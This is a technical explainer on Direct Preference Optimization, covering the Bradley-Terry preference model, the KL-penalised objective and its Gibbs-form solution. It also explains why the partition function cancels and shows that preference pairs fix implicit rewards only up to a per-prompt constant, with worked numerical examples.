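# DPO's implicit reward: what preference pairs determine, and what off-policy pairs do to the estimates

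## Preference comparisons, the reference model and the training objective

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one response as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to train a language model on human judgements. DPO does without the separate network that RLHF trains to score responses, but a DPO-trained model still defines a score for any response, called the implicit reward. This reward is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under a fixed reference model, usually the model before training.

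Anyone with the trained model and the reference model can compute DPO's implicit reward for any response, including responses absent from the training data, but the preference pairs only partly determine it. A comparison gives information about only the difference between two rewards, not their common level. A finite set of comparisons leaves much else undetermined, especially for responses that the reference model would almost never produce. These limits come from the training objective behind DPO, which predates DPO and combines a statistical model of human choice with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

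### The probability of a response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws the next token from that distribution. For a response y made up of the tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of the parts:

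π(y|x) = π(t₁|x) × π(t₂|x, t₁) × … × π(tₙ|x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In preference training, an action is a complete response, and the policy is the language model being trained.

No factor in the product exceeds 1, so long responses have tiny probabilities. If every token in a 200-token response has probability 0.5, the response has probability 0.5²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the token probabilities. With natural logarithms, this response has a log-probability of about −139, and one twice as long with the same token probabilities has about −277. Even if every token had probability 0.9, the 200-token response would have a log-probability of about −21.

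Long responses thus normally have large negative log-probabilities, which are a poor guide to their quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested log-probability as a measure of quality in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. When labellers compared summaries from the models trained on human feedback, log-probability under a supervised model matched their choices 50% of the time or less, no better than chance. The project's learned reward models matched them 62% of the time.

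The change in a response's log-probability from one model to another is more useful than the log-probability itself. Measured from the reference model π_ref to the trained model π, this change is the log-ratio, log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Small changes per token can add up to a large log-ratio over a long response. For example, if training raises the probability of each token in a 200-token response from 0.50 to 0.51, the log-ratio is about 4, and the response becomes about 52 times as probable.

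### From comparisons to rewards

Preference training relies on comparisons because people find them easier to give than scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on human choices. They found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained absolute scores. Experiments on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

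To get from choices to a numerical reward, one needs a model of how rewards produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that item 1 beats item 2 is its share of the two strengths, p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward, p = e^r, and dividing top and bottom by p₁ gives the form that preference training uses:

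P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic (or sigmoid) function σ turns any real number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the two rewards gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 (odds of 2.7 to 1), and a gap of 5 gives 0.993 (odds of about 148 to 1). Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 3 to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

The model makes two strong assumptions about human judgement: that one number per response captures everything that matters to the choice, and that these numbers combine consistently across pairs. If judges pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each reward gap is 1. The gap between A and C must then be 2, which means judges pick A over C 88% of the time. Real judgements don't always fit this pattern. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, lists several reasons: preferences drift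 during and after labelling, they depend on context and framing, they can be circular when the choice is complex, and they mix many qualities (helpfulness, honesty, tone, length) that a reward reduces to one number.

The model also doesn't distinguish disagreement between labellers from uncertainty within each labeller. The fitted reward gap is about 0.4 whether 60% of labellers always choose A and 40% always choose B, or every labeller is nearly indifferent and chooses A 60% of the time.

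People often disagree about comparisons, even when they have settled on the same criteria. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. If all pairs had the same reward gap and judges chose independently, 73% agreement would correspond to a gap of about 1.65, at which each judge picks the better summary 84% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four texts and agreed among themselves about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. A single label is therefore weak evidence about a reward gap. The mathematics of DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", which seems fair.

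### Why training penalises distance from the reference model

Once a reward has been estimated, the next step is to train the policy to produce the responses with the highest reward. But the estimate comes from limited data, and enough optimisation will lead the policy to responses where it is wrong. Stiennon and colleagues measured this by optimising a series of policies against one reward model, letting some move further from the starting policy than others, and asking labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores correlated negatively with the labellers' choices. The same thing happened with ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap, so the problem is not limited to learned rewards.

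The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. Training then seeks the policy π that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here E is the average over prompts x from the training set and responses y from the policy. The constant β sets the price of moving, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

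KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, taken over responses from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, to which the reference model gives 0.5 each and the policy gives 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, so the measure is not symmetric, and the common phrase "KL distance" is imprecise, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) points out.

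The order of the two models matters in the KL penalty because the penalty weights each response by its probability under the policy. Responses that the policy produces often and the reference model produces rarely add a lot to the penalty, but a response that the policy almost never produces adds almost nothing, however likely it is under the reference model.

Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so training code estimates the divergence from samples. It samples responses from the policy, adds up each response's token log-probabilities under the policy and under the reference model, and subtracts the reference total from the policy total. In effect, the reward for each sampled response becomes r(x,y) − β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. For the response that became 52 times as probable, the log-ratio is about 4, so the penalty is 0.4 at β = 0.1 and 4 at β = 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement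 Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, which gives the reward at the end of the response and applies the penalty at each token.

Besides guarding against errors in the reward, the penalty keeps the policy within the range of texts on which the reward model was trained. It also discourages collapse onto a single high-scoring answer, as both Stiennon and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues note. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty defined part of the task. Labellers judged only the style of a continuation, such as whether it was positive in tone, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. A policy trained under this objective therefore reflects the reference model's information about which responses are acceptable, as well as the reward.

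β is hard to choose in practice. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that practitioners later returned to a small fixed β, and that some recent recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Those recipes dropped it in reinforcement learning for agents, often with rewards that a program can verify. The penalty is still standard when the reward is a model of human preference, and DPO takes both β and π_ref from it.

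### The two-stage method that DPO replaces

RLHF starts from a model trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate good responses, and has two stages. In the first, the fine-tuned model produces pairs of responses, labellers choose between them, and developers fit an explicit reward model to the choices. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Its loss on each pair is −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.007 when the preferred response leads by 5. In the second stage, developers freeze the reward model and train the policy on the penalised objective. Drawing discrete tokens is not differentiable, so developers cannot use ordinary gradient descent on the objective. They use reinforcement learning instead, most often proximal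 policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability towards those that score well after the penalty.

Labellers preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained with this method, to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. But the reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, and the whole procedure requires several large models and constant sampling from the policy. Lambert's *Lecture 6* describes DPO as collapsing both stages, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, into one supervised-style loss on the preference pairs. DPO can do this because the penalised objective has an exact solution that ties each reward to a policy. However, DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs,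 with no fresh samples from the policy during training, so the origin of those pairs matters.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs

In reinforcement learning, data are on-policy only if the current version of the policy generated them. The RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* explains that work on preference training uses the term more loosely, to include responses from the same edition of the model, such as the checkpoint from just before preference training. In this sense, both responses in an on-policy pair come from the model being trained or a recent checkpoint of it, while an off-policy pair has responses from another source, such as a different model or a human writer. Many datasets mix the two. For example, Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, the original Reddit authors and various baselines.

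The standard DPO recipe starts by sampling both responses in each pair from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that in practice developers would rather reuse public datasets, whose responses came from an earlier model. That model can serve as the reference if it is available. Otherwise, they first fine-tune a substitute on the preferred responses in the data, to narrow the gap between the reference model and the model that produced the responses.

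An early experiment suggests that the value of fresh pairs depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues compared reward models fitted only to samples from the original model with reward models that they kept refitting to new samples as the policy changed. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with the refitted reward model 71% of the time. For the style tasks, they had no clear preference. The experiment used two-stage RLHF, not DPO, but the same concern applies to DPO, because judgements about one model's responses may be a poor guide to the responses of a model that has since changed.

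"On-policy" can also mean either that a response is likely under the reference model or that it is likely under the current policy. The two meanings coincide at the first training step, because the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model and every log-ratio is zero, but they diverge as training changes the policy. If training lowers the probability of each token in a 200-token response from 0.50 to 0.45, the response's log-ratio falls to −21, and the policy now produces it more than a billion times less often than the reference model does. Late in a run, the policy may also readily produce responses that the reference model would almost never have produced, and a pair of such responses is still on-policy by the definition above.

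## Deriving the DPO loss and seeing the partition function cancel

The derivation of DPO starts with the exact solution to RLHF's penalised objective, which expresses the best policy in terms of the reward. Rearranging this formula gives the reward in terms of the policy, and substituting that into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss on preference pairs. The formula contains a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute for text. DPO is practical because this sum cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared.

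### The policy that maximises the objective

The objective is an average over prompts, so one can take a single prompt x and look for the best distribution over its responses. The KL divergence is itself an average over responses from the policy, so the reward and the penalty fit inside one average:

J(π) = E[r(x,y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Here J(π) is the value of the objective for the policy π, and E is now an average over responses only. The next step turns the reward into a logarithm too, using r/β = log exp(r/β). With −β taken outside the average, the two logarithms combine:

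J(π) = −β · E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)))]

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression beneath it, which is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. But a KL divergence compares two probability distributions, and these reweighted probabilities don't usually add to 1. They add to the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

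Dividing by Z(x) turns them into a proper distribution, known as a Gibbs distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The expression beneath the policy therefore equals Z(x) · π*(y|x). Z(x) is the same for every response, so its logarithm comes out of the average:

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second term depends on the policy. That a KL divergence is never negative, and zero only for identical distributions, is known as Gibbs' inequality, and the proof takes one line. Since log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1,

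−KL(π ‖ π*) = Σ_y π · log(π*/π) ≤ Σ_y π · (π*/π − 1) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

The unique best policy is therefore π*, and the maximum of the objective is β · log Z(x). Any other policy falls short of this maximum by β · KL(π ‖ π*). *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives the identity in this form and requires Z(x) to be finite and the policies to give positive probability to the same responses.

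### An example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, and β = 1. The table gives the reference model's probabilities, the true rewards, and the values computed from them.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward r | Reference probability × exp(r) | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.358 | −0.334 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.584 | 0.666 |
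| C | 0.199 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.052 | −1.334 |
| D | 0.001 | 3 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 1.666 |

The fourth column sums to Z ≈ 3.795, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal probability. The last column is the log-ratio of the optimal policy to the reference model, which is the implicit reward when β = 1. Each implicit reward is the true reward minus log Z ≈ 1.334.

Response D stays rare even though it has the highest reward. Its probability rises by a factor of 5.3, more than any other response's, but only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 190. At β = 1, D's reward would have to be log 300 ≈ 5.7 higher than B's for the two to be equally likely, but it is only 1 higher. A policy that always produced D would have a reward of 3 and a penalty of log 1,000 ≈ 6.9, so its objective would be −3.9. The objective is 0.8 for always producing B, 1.10 for the reference model, and 1.33 for the optimal policy.

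At a smaller β of 0.1, the reward factors are exp(10), exp(20), 1 and exp(30), and D has 98.7% of the probability. D becomes more probable than B when β falls below about 0.175. A response's probability under the optimal policy therefore depends on its reward, its reference probability and β, so the most probable response need not be the one with the highest reward.

### Why Z(x) is out of reach for text

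With four possible responses, Z is a sum of four terms. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^940 responses of exactly 200 tokens, and each adds a term to Z. Computing each term also requires a reward, which DPO doesn't have at the start.

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference model, so one could try to get around the first problem by sampling some responses, scoring them and taking the mean. This estimate can be poor because a few rare responses with high rewards can account for nearly all of the average. In the example at β = 0.1, D supplies 98.7% of Z, but 100 samples from the reference model miss D about 90% of the time. When they do, the estimate is typically about 74 times too small. Rafailov and colleagues note that Z(x) still takes a lot of computation to estimate, even with a fitted reward model.

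Some methods do use Z(x), but they start from known rewards. *Beyond Normalization* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) builds on a technique that trains an approximation to Z(x) alongside the policy, for questions whose answers a program scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The reference model is the policy that generated the current batch of answers. The identity above then implies that this policy's accuracy on a question equals β · log Z(x) minus β times its KL divergence from the optimum. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, the second term averaged less than 0.004, so β · log Z(x) alone was a good estimate of accuracy. The paper uses this estimate to pick questions that the model answered correctly about half the time.

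*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) transforms the reward so that the partition function Z can be computed exactly. If each response's reward is its quantile among the reference model's responses, the reference model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, ignoring ties. Z is then β · (exp(1/β) − 1) for every prompt, or about 1.72 at β = 1.

Both methods use information about how good the responses to a prompt are in absolute terms. Preference pairs don't contain that information, and DPO is set up so that it doesn't need Z(x).

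### Earlier uses of the Gibbs formula

The formula for π* is much older than DPO. It comes from statistical physics, where the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy divided by the temperature. In preference training, the negative of the reward takes the place of energy and β the place of temperature. (Physicists write β for the inverse of temperature, which can confuse.)

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, applied the same argument to control problems. The controller could choose the probabilities of a system's next state directly, at a cost equal to the KL divergence from the system's uncontrolled behaviour. Todorov normalised the reweighted probabilities and used the fact that the divergence is smallest when the distributions match. In one example, a fair coin incurs a cost of 1 whenever it lands heads, and the best way to bias it makes heads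 come up 27% of the time. Making heads impossible would increase the divergence by more than it reduced the expected cost of heads. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, applied the formula to whole sequences of states and found a minimum cost of −log Z, the counterpart of the maximum β · log Z above. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) derives similar distributions differently, by treating each step as "optimal" with a probability proportional to exp(reward) and inferring which actions are likely given that every step was optimal.

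In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought KL-penalised control to models that generate sequences. They trained a recurrent network on melodies, kept a fixed copy as the reference, and trained a second network on rewards based on music theory while penalising its divergence from the copy. Listeners rated the second network's melodies as more pleasing than the original network's.

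Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. They point out that without the KL penalty, the policy would collapse onto the highest-scoring response even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A language model should normally be able to give more than one answer, so they consider the spread of π* part of the goal of training.

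These methods all derive a policy from a reward. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) resembles DPO in that it fits the policy to the Gibbs distribution by supervised learning, but it still needs a numerical return for each action to set the weights. DPO instead uses the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the Gibbs formula gives

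log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward of the optimal policy, and a computer can calculate it from two log-probabilities. The second is the intractable part, but it depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ depends on r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂), and both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x). Subtracting one from the other removes it:

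P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β · log[π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β · log[π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)])

In the example, the true rewards of B and A are 2 and 1, and their implicit rewards are 0.666 and −0.334. Both gaps are 1, so both sets of rewards give a 73% probability that judges prefer B. Z(x) cancels exactly, however large or hard to estimate it is, but only if the two responses share a prompt, because Z(x) generally differs between prompts.

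### The loss

The preference formula still contains π*, which nobody knows. DPO replaces it with a trainable policy π_θ, where θ stands for the model's parameters, and chooses θ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. With m for the margin of a pair, the loss is the average over the dataset of −log σ(m), where

m = β · log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

As before, y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. The DPO loss is the loss for an explicit reward model, with implicit rewards in place of the model's scores.

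Fitting a reward in this way also trains the policy, with no second stage, because every policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward. If we substitute r = β · log(π_θ/π_ref) into the Gibbs formula, the reweighted probability π_ref · exp(r/β) becomes π_θ. This already sums to 1, so Z = 1 and π* = π_θ.

The loss for each pair uses four log-probabilities, two from the model being trained and two from the reference model. The reference model's log-probabilities never change. Rafailov and colleagues implement the loss in a few lines of code. Their defaults were β = 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, reached gradually over the first 150 steps, but they used β = 0.5 for summarisation.

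β enters the loss because it converts log-ratios into units of reward. Multiplying the reward and β by the same positive number leaves π* unchanged, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* points out, but it does change the preference probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. A preference of 73% always corresponds to a margin of 1. At β = 1, the policy expresses this by making the preferred response e ≈ 2.7 times as probable relative to the rejected one as it was under the reference model. At β = 0.1, the log-ratios must differ by 10, which is a factor of about 22,000. Spread over a response of 200 tokens, that is a change of about 5% in the probability of each token.

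### The gradient and its weight

Training lowers the loss by following its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, in reverse. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). Within the margin, only the log-probabilities under π_θ depend on θ, so the reference model's terms vanish from the derivative. By the chain rule, the gradient for one pair is

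∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

The bracket is the direction that raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The weight σ(−m) scales the pair's contribution in that direction, and equals the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the opposite label. At the start of training every margin is 0, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair that the model ranks correctly with a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.12, and a pair that it ranks incorrectly with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.88. At a margin of 5, the weight is below 0.01 and the pair has almost no further effect.

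The sign inside σ is easy to get wrong. Rafailov and colleagues swap the two responses in an appendix and get σ(m), which would give the most weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly. The gradient in their main text is correct, as is the step-by-step version in Lambert's lecture.

Suppose many judges compare A and B in the example, and 73% prefer B. When the margin in favour of B reaches 1, each label for B pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.27, and each label for A pushes it down with a weight of 0.73. Labels for B are 2.7 times as common, so the two pushes balance and the margin stops moving. The average loss is then 0.58, down from 0.69 at the start, and it cannot go lower because the judges disagree. The weight thus lets the policy settle at the reward gap implied by the labels.

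Without the weight, nothing limits how far the log-probability of a rejected response can fall, so the objective has no minimum. Rafailov and colleagues tested such an objective, which raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. The resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts were mostly the word "when" repeated.

However, the weight depends only on the margin. If the log-ratios of both responses fall by the same amount, the weight and the loss don't change. DPO therefore controls the gap between the two log-ratios without directly controlling the probability of either response.

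### Rankings of several responses

The cancellation isn't special to pairs. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings of K responses, by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best of all K, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. If y₁ is ranked first, y₂ second and so on, the probability of the whole ranking is

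P(y₁, y₂, …, y_K | x) = Π_k exp(r(x,y_k)) / [exp(r(x,y_k)) + exp(r(x,y_{k+1})) + … + exp(r(x,y_K))]

The product runs over k from 1 to K. Replacing each reward by the implicit reward plus β · log Z(x) multiplies every exponential by Z(x)^β. This factor appears in the numerator of each fraction and in every term of its denominator, so it cancels.

With the true rewards from the example, judges pick B first with probability e²/(e² + e + 1) = 0.665 and then prefer A to C with probability 0.731, so the ranking B, A, C has probability 0.486, the product of the two. The implicit rewards give the same probabilities. Their exponentials are the ratios of optimal to reference probability, which are 1.947 for B, 0.716 for A and 0.264 for C. With two responses, the product reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, because the last factor, for the only response left, is always 1. For longer rankings, the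 loss is the negative logarithm of the product, with π_θ in place of π*.

### What the derivation assumes

The algebra is exact, but the conclusion that minimising the loss recovers the optimal RLHF policy rests on four assumptions.

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, or the Plackett-Luce model for rankings. Z(x) would cancel in any model that uses only differences in reward. The logistic curve matters because it fixes how large a gap each preference rate implies. If the judges follow some other curve, DPO still fits log-ratios to the labels, but their differences no longer equal the differences in reward.
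- The reference model gives positive probability to every response. If π_ref(y|x) were 0, any policy that produced y would pay an infinite penalty, so π* would give it probability 0 as well and the log-ratio would be log(0/0), which has no meaning. Todorov imposes the matching rule on controllers, which may not use transitions that are impossible for the uncontrolled system. Language models normally meet this condition, because the function that turns their outputs into token probabilities never returns exactly 0. But it permits probabilities as small as D's, or far smaller.
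- The policy can represent any distribution over responses, separately for each prompt. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) states the condition as a "tabular" policy, meaning one with a separate adjustable value for every prompt and response. A real language model shares its parameters across all of them, so π* may be a distribution that no setting of the parameters produces, and the fitted log-ratios then depend on which pairs are in the data.
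- There are enough comparisons, and training gets to the minimum of the loss. In the example, the policy settles at the right gap between A and B because many judges compared them and 27% chose A. If the data held a single comparison, won by B, a larger margin would always lower the loss. The comparisons must also link the responses to one another, since labels for A against B contain no information about C or D.

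## What comparisons determine about a reward, and the constant they leave free

Judges' choices depend only on the differences between rewards, so many reward functions lead to the same choices, and no number of comparisons can distinguish between them. Statisticians say that a type of data identifies a quantity if an infinite and exhaustive supply of that data would determine it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) applies this definition to rewards, and counts as success any reward function that leads to the same optimal behaviour as the true one.

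Infinite preference data would include enough comparisons of every pair of responses to every prompt to show exactly how often judges choose each response. Real datasets are far smaller, but the infinite case shows what would remain unknown however many pairs developers collected.

Exact choice probabilities determine the gaps in reward, because each probability p corresponds to a single gap on the logistic curve, log[p/(1 − p)]. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this argument in *When Your AIs Deceive You* to show that comparisons determine rewards up to an added constant. In the example with four responses, judges prefer D to B, B to A and A to C, each 73% of the time. D's reward is therefore 1 above B's, 2 above A's and 3 above C's, but the comparisons don't determine the common level of the four rewards.

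### Rewards that give the same choices and the same policy

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards r and r′ equivalent if

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)

for some function f. The amount f(x) can differ between prompts, but it must be the same for every response to one prompt. This relation sorts all possible rewards into equivalence classes, and two lemmas explain why the classes matter.

Lemma 1 states that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and f(x) drops out of it:

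[r(x,y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x,y₂) + f(x)] = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)

For rankings, every exponential in the Plackett-Luce formula gains the same factor exp(f(x)), which cancels just as the partition function did.

Conversely, if two rewards r and r′ give the same probability for every pair, the gap between any two responses is the same under both, so r′(x,y₁) − r(x,y₁) equals r′(x,y₂) − r(x,y₂). The two rewards then differ by the same amount for every response to the prompt, which makes them equivalent. Even infinitely many comparisons within prompts therefore identify only the equivalence class of the true reward.

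By Lemma 2, equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. In the Gibbs formula, adding f(x) to the reward multiplies π_ref · exp(r/β) by exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Z(x) is the sum of these terms, so it is multiplied by the same factor, and each response's probability, which is its term divided by Z(x), doesn't change. If we add 10 to all four rewards in the example, Z rises from 3.795 to about 83,600, but the optimal probability of B is still 0.584. The addition has no effect on the optimal policy because it depends only on the prompt, which the policy doesn't control.

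### The one reward in each class that a policy can represent

DPO can only represent rewards of the form β · log(π/π_ref), but Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues shows that every equivalence class contains one, provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response a positive probability. If r is any reward in a class and π* is its optimal policy, then by the rearranged Gibbs formula, r − β · log Z(x) equals β · log(π*/π_ref). The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the result stays in the class.

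Their Proposition 1 adds that each class contains only one such reward. Suppose that two policies π and π′ had equivalent implicit rewards:

β · log[π′(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + f(x)

Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives π′(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(f(x)/β). Each policy's probabilities sum to 1, so summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β). So f(x) = 0, and the two policies are the same.

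For a given reference model and β, policies thus correspond one-to-one with equivalence classes of rewards. Fitting a policy by DPO amounts to choosing a class, and comparisons cannot identify the reward more precisely than that.

Statisticians who fit Bradley-Terry models also have to pick one reward from each class, usually by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for instance, requires the scores to sum to zero. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that each class also has a member without a reference model, of the form β · log p(y|x), where p is a probability distribution. The table gives four members of the class from the example, with β = 1.

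| Response | True reward | Rewards that sum to zero | log p | DPO's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −2.440 | −0.334 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | −1.440 | 0.666 |
| C | 0 | −1.5 | −3.440 | −1.334 |
| D | 3 | 1.5 | −0.440 | 1.666 |

The gaps are the same in every column and only the levels differ, though for text they can differ enormously. If a prompt had 10^940 equally good responses, each response's log p would be about −2,164, while its implicit reward under DPO would be 0. The distribution p is also a very different policy from DPO's optimal policy. D has a probability of 64% under p but about 0.5% under DPO's policy, because only DPO's policy depends on how rare D is under the reference model.

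### What the implicit reward leaves out

A trained model's implicit reward for a response is a definite number, not one defined only up to a constant, because the trained model and the reference model each give the response a definite probability. Adding a nonzero constant to all the implicit rewards for a prompt would mean the policy's probabilities no longer sum to 1.

The unknown quantity is the offset, which is the true reward minus the implicit one. Even for a perfectly trained model, this offset is β · log Z(x), or 1.334 in the example. If a second prompt has four responses with the same reference probabilities but true rewards that are each 5 lower (−4, −3, −5 and −2), its offset is −3.666 and its implicit rewards are the same as the first prompt's. An implicit reward of 0.666 therefore corresponds to a true reward of 2 on the first prompt and −3 on the second.

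The missing offset equals the maximum of the penalised objective for the prompt, and it serves as a baseline in reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues explain that subtracting it from the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can make PPO's gradient estimates much less noisy. Developers therefore approximate it with a learned value function or with the reward of a human-written response. DPO's implicit reward needs no baseline because the offset is already absent.

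One might hope to recover the offset by estimating Z(x) from samples, with implicit rewards in place of the unknown true ones. But exp(implicit reward/β) is just π/π_ref, and its average under the reference model is the same for every policy:

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = Σ_y π(y|x) = 1

The logarithm of 1 is 0, so this procedure gives an offset of zero for every prompt, whatever the true rewards are. A finite sample may give an average far from 1, such as 0.013 if the sample misses D in the example at β = 0.1. That shortfall is sampling error and gives no information about the true reward's level.

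Averaging the implicit rewards doesn't help either. Over responses from the policy, the average is β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, or 0.21 in the example at β = 1. Over responses from the reference model, it is minus β times the divergence in the other direction, or −0.23. Both averages measure how far training has moved the policy, and the second prompt would give the same two numbers even though its responses are much worse.

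### Why the scale is not free

Doubling every reward changes the predicted choice probabilities, unlike adding a constant to every reward. For example, a 73% preference becomes an 88% one, so exact probabilities determine the scale of the rewards.

Rewards are measured in units of annotator noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each annotator judges a response by its reward plus a personal bias, and that the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows the standard logistic distribution. If the biases were twice as large, the probability of choosing the first response would be σ((r₁ − r₂)/2), and the fitted model would halve every reward gap. A careful group of annotators would therefore produce larger reward gaps than a careless group with the same standards.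 At the same β, a policy trained on the careful group's choices would move further from the reference model.

Without noise, judges would always choose the better response, and the comparisons would determine only the order of the rewards, not their scale. Rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would fit as well as 30, 20, 10 and 0. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons therefore contain more information about the reward than perfect ones. But this depends on knowing the form of the noise.

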